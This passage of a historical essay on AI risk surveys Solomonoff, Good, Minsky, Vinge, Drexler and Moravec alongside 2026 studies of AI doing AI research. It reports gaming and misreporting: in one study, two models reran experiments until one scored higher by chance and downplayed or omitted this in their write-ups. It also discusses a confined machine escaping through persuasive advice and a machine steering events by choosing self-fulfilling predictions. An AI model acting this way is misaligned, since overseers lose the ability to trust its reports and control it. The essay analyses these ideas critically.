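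For chips, β seems to be well below 1. If progress is steady, β equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of what it improves. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported, from an early version of the study by Bloom and colleagues, that research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year. Effort therefore had to grow by about that much to keep progress steady. Doubling every two years is continuous growth of about 35% a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2, which would move Solomonoff's infinity only from 2036 to about 2040.

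Chips are an unusually favourable case. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 3, far too high for the model to produce an infinity. Estimates for AI software fall on both sides of 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collected figures suggesting that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Most estimates put the improvement in AI software's efficiency at three- to tenfold a year. Depending on the figures chosen, β is about 0.3 to 1.1, though one much lower estimate of progress in small models would put it above 1.5.

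These calculations also assume that doubling the number of scientists doubles the rate of progress, but in practice people duplicate each other's work. If the rate of progress grows only as c^λ, with λ less than 1, the infinity requires β to be less than λ, which is harder to satisfy. Solomonoff's second afterthought amounts to claiming that λ is greater than 1 for machines because they communicate so well. He had no measurements to support this, and the parts of a large machine can duplicate work too.

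### AI doing AI research in 2026

Solomonoff's milestone C required only a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement, and such a machine now exists. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing the text on which to train a language model. Each model or expert designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding program ran the experiments for everyone. All had the same budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip.

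Jaffe and Sherburn scored a model by how much less computing it needed to reach the same result as the best expert. If an expert took 40 hours to reach a score and a model took 20, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 a run, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. The multiplier among leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

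This looks like the kind of acceleration in Solomonoff's equations, but a second measure in the same study does not. The quality of a model's final result, regardless of how much computing it took, doubled only about every 14.6 months, and this rate showed no sign of increasing. The newer models reached good answers much sooner but did not find proportionately better ones. The tasks also had quick, reliable scores, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the tasks, the multipliers fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could have been chance.

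None of the 540 classified submissions contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this is weaker evidence against the machines than it seems. Most people, like most of the better models, combined existing methods. A week or so of experiments on a single chip may not be enough for anyone to invent something.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested more directly whether AI can invent new methods. They gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to devise a new way of training AI systems, and compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that was not in the models' training data. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, mostly by copying older methods, and Claude Fable 5 achieved essentially none. Two newer models that had probably been trained on the paper describing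 the human method did better but did not match it. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, though improving exceptionally fast.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from two case studies, and cautioned that the benchmarks on which agents make progress cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also had models design new tests, but its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In 2026, machines could do much of a researcher's work but could not yet replace the researcher.

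Milestone F would need them to do that job ten thousand times over, yet one measurement looks surprisingly close to it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast one leading company was improving its models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. In Solomonoff's second equation, progress is proportional to c, so an 80% gain from machines means c is about 1.8. Taken literally, this means the machines were contributing nearly as much as the company's human researchers.

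That reading is too generous. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Anthropic had also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if the factor of two is right, Anthropic's machines were making people faster, whereas Solomonoff's model adds machine scientists that could continue the work without people. If people must still do a tenth of the work, and machines do the rest instantly, research becomes ten times as fast and then stops accelerating.

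Solomonoff's model also assumes that its scientists need nothing except computers to think with. In practice, AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. More machine scientists do not help much if they are all waiting for the same chips, but a machine that chooses its experiments better does, which is why the multiplier in *TasteVal* matters.

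Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback was strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or computing. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. In their model, this would require each additional point on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated about 9% from engineers' reports, so the feedback was too weak, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

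Their estimate left out improvements in the choice of experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn added these, the feedback became strong enough over most of the plausible range, but only in a laboratory where AI did all the research. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, the feedback was strong enough only in the upper half of the range, and nowhere in the range once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI have warned that the data behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realise, and suggested running experiments to get better data. Even so, researchers in 2026 could measure the quantities that Solomonoff had to guess.

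### A century of inventions in one year

Solomonoff was more interested in what a scientific community a hundred times larger would do to society. He listed some products of the previous hundred years: relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear power, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers. A person might take years to understand any one of them. He asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year.

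The comparison holds only if a hundred times as many scientists make discoveries a hundred times as fast, which Bloom and colleagues found to be wrong for chips. It also leaves out construction time. A thousand brilliant physicists could perhaps work out a fusion bomb in a week, but they would still need factories to make the fuel. Such delays would affect inventions in software and mathematics less, so the shock would probably be uneven.

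Solomonoff's worry does not depend on the exact figure. New technologies had usually spread slowly enough for people to adjust, but people had still sometimes used them very badly. Solomonoff thought nuclear weapons had brought neither military success nor security, and that nuclear power in the United States had cost much more than anyone expected, although people had had decades to think about both. With less time, they would presumably do worse. In 1960, Norbert Wiener had made a similar argument about the speed of machines, but he was thinking of a single machine that acts before its owner can stop it, whereas Solomonoff's problem arises even if every machine does what it should.

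Solomonoff proposed using the machines to solve the problem they would create. First, they could explain each new technology. He expected milestone B to give people a much better understanding of the human mind, which would help the machines explain things in terms people could follow. He thought people would be foolish to use at all a technology that was impossible to explain.

This rule would be hard to keep. People already use medicines without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are safe and effective, and few would refuse a cure for cancer because the explanation was too difficult. C. M. Cade's argument about rival nations also applies, since a country that refused every technology it could not understand might fall behind a rival that accepted some of them.

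### Predictions that change what they predict

The machines' second task would be to predict the results of policies. Solomonoff thought that people mostly chose policies blindly, guided more by what they wanted than by what was likely to happen. Machines at milestone G would have better models of society and far more computing power, but he recognised that some difficulties would remain. Nobody can be sure that no better model exists, quantum mechanics limits all prediction, and people can bias the answer by choosing what information to give the machine or by asking a loaded question.

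He thought the most important limit for social questions was that a public prediction can change what happens. For example, drivers avoid a bridge if a forecaster announces that it will be jammed, which keeps it clear, and they all use it if the forecaster announces that it will be clear, which jams it. Even a machine that could predict exactly how drivers would react could not make either announcement come true.

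A more specific forecast can sometimes avoid this. Suppose 900 drivers would use the bridge if they expected it to be empty, and every 100 cars in the forecast deters 50 of them. A forecast of 600 cars then deters 300 drivers, leaving exactly 600. This works only because the drivers react gradually and predictably, and there may be no such number for an election or a war.

Other predictions make themselves true. If people believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. In Solomonoff's own example, a prediction that many people will be hurt and a prediction that nobody will be hurt would each come true if made public. Since either would be accurate, accuracy is no basis for choosing which to publish. He suggested giving the machine "ethical guidelines" for choosing, or having a person decide.

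This is a bigger concession than he seems to have noticed. A machine that chooses between predictions of this kind is choosing what will happen, because whichever one it announces will come true. If it did this often enough on important questions, it would in effect have taken over without making a single false statement. Having a person choose instead helps only if the machine reveals all the predictions that would come true, which the person has no other way to learn.

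### The machines' own aims

Solomonoff's paper barely addresses what goals the machines themselves might have, except in the phrase "ethical guidelines". Elsewhere he treats them as tools for explaining, predicting and making computers cheaper. He worried that people would use the results unwisely, and he ended by promising a future "far more exciting than the wildest eras of the past". Wiener had warned 25 years earlier about machines that pursue the wrong purpose, and Good had mentioned the extermination of the human race alongside his first use of "explosion".

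Both of his remedies depend on machines that tell the truth, so the omission undermines them. To guard against biased questions, he wanted the predicting machine to have independent access to all available information. A machine with aims of its own could use that access to work out which explanations and predictions would get people to do what it wanted. By milestone G, nobody could check its work, because it would have many times the capacity of the whole computer science community.

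Owen and Bye have already found a small example of the problem. When the two models they tested failed to find a better training method, the models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored higher by chance. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would make their results look better than they were. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye discovered this only by checking the work themselves, and they could not tell how much of it was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

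## Proposals for dealing with the danger in the 1980s

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff said little about what the machines themselves would want. Five other writers of the period came closer to addressing this. They all accepted that machines might surpass people, but they disagreed about what to do. I. J. Good suggested asking the machine for moral guidance. Marvin Minsky warned against asking machines to carry out wishes that people cannot state even to themselves. Eric Drexler wanted people to prepare because he thought they could not stop developing such machines. Vernor Vinge doubted that anyone could foresee enough to prepare well. Hans Moravec thought people should accept the machines as their heirs.

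### Good's plan to ask the machine

In 1959 Good had said that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human beings. His 1982 paper "Ethical machines" addressed the problem that nobody can say exactly what a good aim includes. In the main passage, quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good observed that after 2,500 years the problems of philosophy were "nowhere near solution". If people must solve them before designing an ethical machine, they may never design one. But an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be better at philosophy than any philosopher, so people might build it first and then ask it for the answers. Good said only that this approach "cannot be ruled out".

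In the same paper he described a more modest method. People would give a machine many examples of behaviour that others had called ethical, along with discussions of ethics, and the machine would work out a consistent theory from them. Developers in 2026 do something similar when they train programs on people's judgements, though they usually want good behaviour rather than a theory.

Good's plan to ask the machine what a trustworthy machine is like is not strictly circular, even though people would need to trust the machine they ask. That machine would only have to answer questions truthfully and do nothing else. It might do so without knowing what is right in general, just as an accountant can be honest about a company's books without having a theory of justice. People could start by building a machine like that, which may be easier than working out a complete ethics, but Good did not say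 how to do it.

Checking the machine's answer is a bigger problem. A mathematician who could never have found a proof can still check it line by line. Philosophers have no comparable test, which is one reason they have disagreed for 2,500 years. People would learn little from an answer that matched what they already believed, but if it implied that something they valued was worthless, they would have to decide whether the machine was wise or faulty with only their own unreliable judgement to guide them.

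Good could have replied that people sometimes recognise a good moral argument they could not have invented. For example, many people who grew up among slave-owners came to oppose slavery after hearing someone else's case against it. But a machine clever enough to find the best argument for a true conclusion could probably also find a very good one for a false conclusion, so the plan would work only if people already knew that the machine was honest.

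A correct answer would also not make the machine good, since the machine, like a swindler, could know what people consider right without acting on it. Someone would still have to turn the answer into the machine's aims, and by then the ultraintelligent machine would exist and, on Good's account, could be designing its successors. It would be safer to ask a machine that was highly skilled at philosophy but not yet at much else, though nobody knew in 1982 whether such a machine would be built before an ultraintelligent one.

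### Minsky's genie

In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984), Minsky reached a similar difficulty by thinking about programming. He expected programmers to stop writing out every step a computer must take and instead express their intentions through gestures and examples, which "intention-understanding programs" would turn into code. He was broadly right, since by 2026 people routinely described what they wanted in ordinary English and let a program write the code.

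Minsky thought this would bring three risks, each worse than the last. The first is that someone who lets a servant choose the means may find out too late that the servant has misunderstood the goal. The more methods the servant is free to use, the greater the danger. Minsky cited "The Monkey's Paw", the story Norbert Wiener had used to make the same point.

The second risk goes beyond Wiener, who had told people to be sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really desired. That advice assumes they have such a purpose. Minsky thought people deceive themselves when they say they know what they want but cannot quite express it. In a later revision of the afterword, he wrote that "Our goals themselves are ambiguous." For example, a woman may want both more money and more free time without having decided how much of one she would give up for the other, so a machine told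 to make her happy would have to decide for her.

The last risk comes from programs that pursue goals and also make themselves more powerful. Minsky thought people would be tempted to build these partly to avoid the effort of working out what they want. He suggested that anyone offered three wishes by a genie would begin with "Tell me, please, what is it that I want the most!" He wrote that "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for machines this powerful to put their own goals ahead of ours.

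The genie's first wish is very close to Good's plan, and Minsky's second risk shows what is wrong with it. If the woman has not settled how much her free time is worth, the genie has no fact to report and can only pick an answer, which she may well come to believe because a genie said it. Solomonoff's machine would have similar power when choosing between predictions that would each come true once announced.

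People can delegate a task without knowing exactly what they want. A couple might ask an architect for a light, comfortable house, then see the drawings, realize they dislike large windows, and ask for changes. Their vague request does no harm because the architect keeps showing them what they will get. Minsky's second risk is therefore a good reason to keep goals open to revision after handing them over, but not to avoid delegating altogether.

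His answer would presumably be the third risk, since a program that is rapidly becoming more powerful may act before the clients have looked at the drawings. He had the least support for this step. His cases were all fictional: the robots of "With Folded Hands", the computer in *Colossus*, HAL from *2001*, and the Mailman, a character in Vinge's own story. He proposed no remedy, and he did not explain why a small accident should produce a machine that puts its goals first when it might just as easily produce one that does nothing useful.

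### The future Vinge could not see

Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In January 1983 he published a short opinion column in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the column's central passage, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

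Vinge noticed the problem as a novelist. A writer who wanted to set an understandable story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress. In a 2001 interview, he said this was because, once machines were as intelligent as people, the creative impulse would no longer come from people, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". He thought John von Neumann had used "singularity" differently, to refer to technical progress in general, whereas Vinge considered a mind cleverer than a human one essential.

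If this were completely true, nobody could prepare for such machines, because every precaution assumes something about what will happen. But Vinge's reason supports only a weaker conclusion. People who knew a machine's aims might still foresee roughly how things would turn out, an objection that also applies to Julius Lukasiewicz's similar doubt in 1974. A far cleverer machine would also have to obey the laws of physics. Nobody can predict events in the detail a novelist needs for a plot. Vinge did not keep to the strong version either, since ten years later he was predicting roughly when the machines would arrive and which safeguards would fail.

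### Drexler's case for preparing

Drexler thought people could foresee enough to prepare. He was an engineer best known for arguing that people would one day build "assemblers", molecular machines able to make almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he discussed assemblers and intelligent machines together because he expected each to speed up the development of the other.

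He began by distinguishing social skill, which would let a machine pass for a person in conversation, from technical skill, which would let it design engines or circuits without needing to understand people. He thought technical skill was enough to transform the world. Signals in electronic circuits travel about a million times as fast as signals in nerves, so he inferred that a brainlike electronic device might think about a million times as fast as a brain. At that speed it would do a century of design work in 53 minutes. Experiments would slow it down less than they slow down scientists, because engineers mostly apply known laws.

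Drexler next argued that nobody could safely stop the research. The first state to combine machine designers with assemblers might be able to arm itself faster than all the others together. If one company or country stopped, someone else would just take the lead. A worldwide ban would need inspectors who could find every small laboratory and every program. He therefore wanted people to use the time they had to design safeguards and improve their institutions. His proposals included sealed laboratories that would let out information but no assemblers, and automatic defences that would work somewhat like an immune system. He also proposed "fact forums", in which experts on opposite sides of a technical question would argue before a referee and publish what they could agree on.

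The speed of the machines also counts against some of these remedies. If a fact forum takes a month, a machine that thinks a million times as fast as a person can do the equivalent of more than 80,000 years of human thinking in that time. Drexler's institutions could help people make decisions before such machines existed, which is why he wanted to start early, but they could hardly keep up with the machines afterwards. The automatic defences would have to stop weapons that nobody had yet invented. People would probably need machine designers to build these defences, so those machines would already have to be trustworthy.

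Drexler's argument that a halt would fail depended on the work being easy to hide. The leading AI systems of 2026 run in data centres that use as much electricity as a town, on chips that only a few factories can make. Inspectors could find these data centres much more easily than the small laboratories he had in mind. This makes a halt more practical than he thought, at least for training the largest systems, although a finished program is still easy to copy. Even if governments could verify a halt, they might not want one, because they would still be under pressure to compete.

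By December 2026 nobody had built a general-purpose assembler, so much of Drexler's plan addressed a danger that had not arrived. The fact forums would have been useful anyway, because a society can use institutions it creates for one problem to deal with others.

### Vinge on why a cage would fail

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) singled out another part of Drexler's position, that people could confine such machines physically or build rules into them, then examine and use their results safely. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution" and thought both kinds of control would fail.

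Vinge argued against physical confinement by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited connection to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release. A year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters, so they would have only a few minutes in which to notice. The machine Good described in 1970 also used advice to gain control, but it did so by choosing its operators step by step over a long period.

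But a prisoner with a thousand years to think and no news from outside may still know nothing about the particular guard at the door. Keepers can also wait a month before acting on any advice, however quickly it arrives, or accept only answers they can check for themselves, such as mathematical proofs. Strict keepers might well hold such a prisoner for a long time, but they would get much less use out of it, and a rival with looser rules would get more.

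The thought experiment also assumes that the machine wants to get out, because it starts with "Imagine yourself" and readers picture a person. Drexler has made a similar point in his later writing. *Engines of Creation* had to guess about machines that did not exist, and Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people should now rethink the subject in the light of real AI systems. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* quotes him as saying that our expectations rest on "biological intuitions". Every intelligence we have known came from evolution, where creatures that did not preserve themselves left no descendants, so we expect any intelligence to want to survive. A machine built to design bridges might have no such drive and might never think of escaping. This is a good answer to the thought experiment, but a weaker answer to the argument suggested by *The Adolescence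 of P-1* that freedom and more computing power are useful for almost any goal.

Vinge argued against built-in rules because he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able, so people competing with each other would prefer the more dangerous models. This is only partly true. A rule that stops a machine from robbing its owner makes it worth more to the owner, just as brakes make a car worth more. Competition works against rules that protect everyone else, because they leave the owner with a less able machine while strangers get the benefit. That is still a serious problem, especially for weapons, but laws have sometimes dealt with similar problems, such as factory smoke.

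He was even more confident that bans would fail. Advances in automation bring such an advantage, he wrote, that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought this would hold even if every government were terrified. But many countries have gone without nuclear weapons under a treaty, which counts against his argument, as it did against C. M. Cade's similar one.

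Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He said one sign that he was wrong would be computer hardware ceasing to improve in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complicated machines. Hardware kept improving, and as of December 2026, four years of his range remained.

He had rejected bans, confinement and rules, so he proposed influencing how the change began. He compared people to someone starting an avalanche, who can choose where to push but may not know which push is best. He favoured what he called intelligence amplification, in which computers and networks make people more capable, which he thought might be easier than building a mind from nothing. He also suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Players later held such tournaments, and for some years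 a person with a computer could beat a computer alone. Then the programs became so strong that the human partner added almost nothing. Chess is only one game, but it suggests that amplification may keep people in control only temporarily.

### Moravec's measurements

As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, Moravec was trying to get a vehicle with a television camera to steer around obstacles, and his program needed several minutes to process each picture. Starting from this slowness, he tried to work out how far computers fell short of a brain in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976).

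The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as a picture of a million dots. He estimated that the visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one simple operation on a picture, such as finding edges, and that the eye handles ten pictures a second. That comes to 10,000 whole-picture operations a second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took at least 160 seconds to do one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this factor to 100,000 for vision because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. A separate calculation from the number of neurons gave a factor of about a million for the whole brain.

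Moravec expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. A machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 at the time, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. Ten years later, the same computing power would cost $1 million. If software kept pace, he expected machines that could think as well as people to start appearing in the late 1980s, and to cost no more than a pocket calculator about fifteen years later.

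Moravec had made the same estimate of the gap in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), where he also asserted that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and only needed faster machines. "With enough power anything will fly", he wrote. His adviser, John McCarthy, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that this was "simply false", and used Moravec's own figures to show it. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take about 44 hours, and a newer PDP-10 could do them in about nine hours. If speed were the only thing missing, a researcher could write a program that ran overnight and understood one picture as well as a person does, but nobody could write that program. McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the power.

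This is a very good objection, but Moravec had a partial answer. When every test takes hours, a researcher can try only a few ideas, and most good ideas come from trying many. McCarthy accepted that the shortest path to AI might include the million-fold increase. Both men were partly right. The programs that learned to recognise objects used methods that AI laboratories did not have in 1976, and researchers could not have made those methods work without far more computing power.

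The forecast for the late 1980s was wrong. Moravec explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his earliest date had assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which nobody funded. Researchers bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones, and their machines stayed at about a million operations a second until around 1990.

For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec redid the calculation by comparing the retina, the part of the human nervous system that scientists understood best, with computer vision programs that detect edges and motion. *The Universal Robot*, a later essay, repeats his result that matching one retina would take a billion calculations a second, about the power of a Cray-2 supercomputer. The whole brain has roughly 10,000 times as many neurons as the part of the retina in his comparison, so he estimated that matching the brain would take ten trillion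 calculations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010, a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030, and machines to reach human-level intelligence by about 2028.

The weak step is extrapolating from the retina to the rest of the brain, because a neuron that helps to store a memory may do much more computation than one that detects an edge. When Moravec later scaled up by volume instead of by number of neurons, he got 100 trillion. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, gave a range of 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Vinge reported a much wider disagreement at a workshop in 1992. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate, but one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another thought they might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power per dollar doubles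 every year and a half, the difference between those two minorities amounts to about 35 years of progress.

Moravec's hardware forecast did much better than his forecast of 1976. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations a second. By 2025, an AI chip priced at about $30,000 delivered more than 30 trillion operations a second for every $1,000, though a chip is not a complete computer. But the Virginia Tech machine's speed did not make it more intelligent than other groups of Macintoshes, which was McCarthy's point. The 2028 date for human-level machines could still prove right or nearly right.

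### Accepting the machines as heirs

Moravec did not think people would stay in charge of such machines. He argued that even machines no smarter than people would be cheaper to make and maintain, could operate in space without air or shelter, and could work on improving their own design. Communities with more machines and fewer people would therefore grow faster, and their human members would become "a parasitic drag". The ratio of people to machines would eventually approach zero, and a descendant of "our culture, but not our genes" would inherit the universe.

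Moravec recommended going ahead despite the danger. He argued that sooner or later a virus will evolve that kills everyone, or an asteroid will hit the Earth, or the Sun will change, and that a bigger and more varied culture has a better chance of surviving each disaster. Since larger disasters are rarer, he thought a culture that grows fast enough can stay ahead of them and has "a finite chance of surviving forever", as he wrote in *Mind Children*. In a 1970s paper he called holding back this growth "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide".

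The mathematics is sound. Suppose a culture has a 1% chance of dying out in each century. After 500 centuries, its chance of having survived is less than 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If growth instead halves the danger every century, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%.

But Moravec was using this argument to defend haste, and it only supports growing eventually. People have existed for at least 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had had a 1% chance of killing everyone in each of those centuries, the chance of lasting this long would have been about one in 500 million, so the real danger from nature is almost certainly much smaller. Waiting an extra hundred years to make the machines safer would therefore add very little natural risk. Moravec would have a better case if he relied on dangers that people create themselves, such as engineered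 viruses, because the long record of survival isn't evidence about those. But machines that displace people are also a danger of that kind.

A more basic problem is that the argument starts with the survival of people and ends with the survival of a culture. The virus on Moravec's list is a disaster because it kills human beings, but in his own forecast, the machines that protect the culture from the virus also reduce the number of human beings to almost nothing. For someone who cares about the people, the result is the same. The culture might not be worth much to anyone either, if Good was right in 1970 that a society of machines without consciousness would be "a zombie world".

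Moravec argued that people should be glad to have capable descendants, because everyone dies anyway and can hope to live on only through children and culture. But parents who die in old age usually leave other people behind, and most would not be consoled to learn that nobody would be born after their children. He also suggested that the machines could store the information in human minds and genes and rebuild a human community if they ever needed one. But a stored description of a person is not a living person, and the machines would decide whether to use it.

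Moravec's most ambitious answer was that people could become machines themselves. While the patient stayed awake, a robot surgeon would copy the brain into a computer a few neurons at a time, testing each copy before removing the original. Even if this worked and the result were the same person, Moravec thought individuals would survive only for a while. He expected them to exchange memories and skills so freely that their individuality would wear away, leaving a single "community mind".

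Moravec's reassurance about storage also conflicts with the rest of his theory. He wrote that the machine society could, and for its own benefit probably should, take along everything that people consider important. But he had argued that people would dwindle because the communities that expand fastest win, and keeping records of an extinct species uses resources too. Unless those records helped it grow, a machine community that discarded them would have the same kind of advantage over its neighbours that the machines had over people.

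## How AI researchers and their critics responded, 1960–1989

Minsky and Moravec, who both worked in AI laboratories, wrote in the 1980s that machines might escape human control or replace people. Yet later writers, including Nick Bostrom in 2014, have claimed that the pioneers of AI mostly did not consider that their work might be dangerous. Researchers' lack of concern would count for very little against the arguments of Wiener and Good unless they had studied those arguments and found them unconvincing.

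### Whether the pioneers considered the danger

Several AI researchers thought about the danger of machines taking over. Arthur Samuel rejected it in a published refutation of Wiener. Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that it was a problem for the distant future, and Minsky asked in 1966 whether people could keep control. The 1972 poll is better evidence because it was not limited to famous people. About half of those who answered its question on takeover thought the risk was more than negligible. Some critics of AI were also worried. According to pedrochaves's *History of AI Risk Thought*, the mathematician Jack Schwartz speculated in the 1980s that intelligent machines could begin a new era that would overwhelm humanity.

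But people can answer a question about a risk without having thought about it before. The researchers who raised the danger in print usually gave it a few sentences in a text about something else. Wiener, a mathematician, and Good, a statistician, wrote more, but neither was known for building AI programs. Nobody founded an organisation to study the problem until after 1990.

Most technical papers do not mention the danger, but this is weak evidence either way about whether researchers had considered it. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications do not discuss how quickly the field would reach human-level machines, although many of the people who wrote them must have had an opinion. They may have had opinions about the danger as well. The claim is therefore too strong if it means that the idea never occurred to the pioneers, but about right if it means that they did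 almost no work on it.

### Machines that do only what people tell them

Samuel replied to Wiener that only what someone has put into a machine can come out. Burck brought this view to business readers in 1964. He sorted public fears about computers into three kinds: that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would become so intelligent that most people would be left with a humiliating role, and that people would hand over important decisions to them, including moral ones, because their answers look so neat.

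Burck thought that people who feared humiliation by computers underestimated how much a programmer has to do. A computer's conclusions follow from its data and its program, so a researcher who wants it to be original must first spell out in detail how to be original. To make a computer write as well as Shakespeare, for example, a programmer would have to work out exactly what makes Shakespeare good and turn every element of it, however trivial, into rules. Burck guessed that the rules would run to several times the length of Shakespeare's works and that writing them might take more talent than Shakespeare had.

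This was a fair description of most programs in 1964, and it gave people good reason to doubt that a machine could suddenly surpass its makers. But it did not fit machines that learned, such as Samuel's checkers program and the Perceptron. Burck described both in the same article but treated them as minor exceptions.

He also wrongly argued that if computers ever surpassed human brainpower, nobody would need to worry about letting them make decisions, because their judgements would be superior too. As Wiener's bottle factory example shows, a machine can be better than its owner at working out how to reach a goal and still pursue a goal that ruins him.

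Burck's final reassurance was that a company that left its decisions to a machine would be an easy target for cleverer rivals. That is true as long as the machine decides worse than a good manager. Once it decides better, or merely faster and more cheaply, competition pushes companies to rely on it. C. M. Cade made that argument about nations two years later.

### The claim that such machines were impossible

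The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in a 1961 book that nobody could build a machine as intelligent as a person, in which case there would be no need to ask whether people could control one. Muehlhauser found the first four chapters so unpersuasive that he stopped reading. Taube relied on Gödel's theorem, but Turing had answered that argument ten years earlier, and Taube did not explain why the theorem should limit a machine any more than a brain. He also argued that translation needs intuition, because the parts of one language do not correspond one to one with the parts of another. He was right that word-by-word translation is poor, but apart from Gödel's theorem he gave hardly any reason to think that a machine could not have something like intuition.

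Paul Armer gave the optimists' answer in "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines", published in a 1963 anthology. He treated intelligence as a continuum on which machines were moving up. He wrote that they might eventually reach a limit, but that there was no evidence they were near it. The anthology's editors, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, went further and said there was no reason at all to suppose that machines would never reach human intelligence.

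Dreyfus (1965), a philosopher at MIT, set out to show that artificial intelligence was close to its limit. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, he argued that every branch of the field had begun with an early success and great optimism, then run into unexpected difficulties. Newell, Shaw and Simon had predicted great things for their chess program, but in October 1960 it lost its last official game in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a good translation. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in geometry, incorrectly predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years.

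Dreyfus also showed how such claims grew as people repeated them. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised Gelernter's program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The proof shows that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Dreyfus found that historians credit it to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD.

He explained the difficulties by arguing that people process information in ways a digital computer cannot. One of his examples was betting on horses. A person usually considers a horse's age, jockey and past results, but can also notice that this horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. A computer that tried to check every possibility would never finish, and one that checked only some would sometimes miss what decided the race.

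Dreyfus found a similar problem in chess. A program needs a definition of when a piece is in danger. A piece under attack may be safe because it is defended, or because capturing it may expose the attacker to checkmate, so a better definition must take in more of the board. Eventually the definition depends on whether other pieces are in danger, which is what it was supposed to define. A human player makes the idea only as precise as the next move requires. Dreyfus thought a computer must use either a crude definition or a circular one.

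He concluded that intelligence is not a continuum. It falls into four areas, and success in one says little about the others:

| Area | Examples | What Dreyfus expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Success |
| Everyday activity without exact rules | Understanding ordinary language, solving riddles, recognising varied patterns | Failure |
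| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, checkers, elementary logic | Success |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go, harder mathematics | Very limited success |

Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who were so encouraged by getting quicksilver from what looked like dirt that they spent centuries trying to make gold from lead. He wrote that "the boundary is near" and that further optimism bordered on self-delusion.

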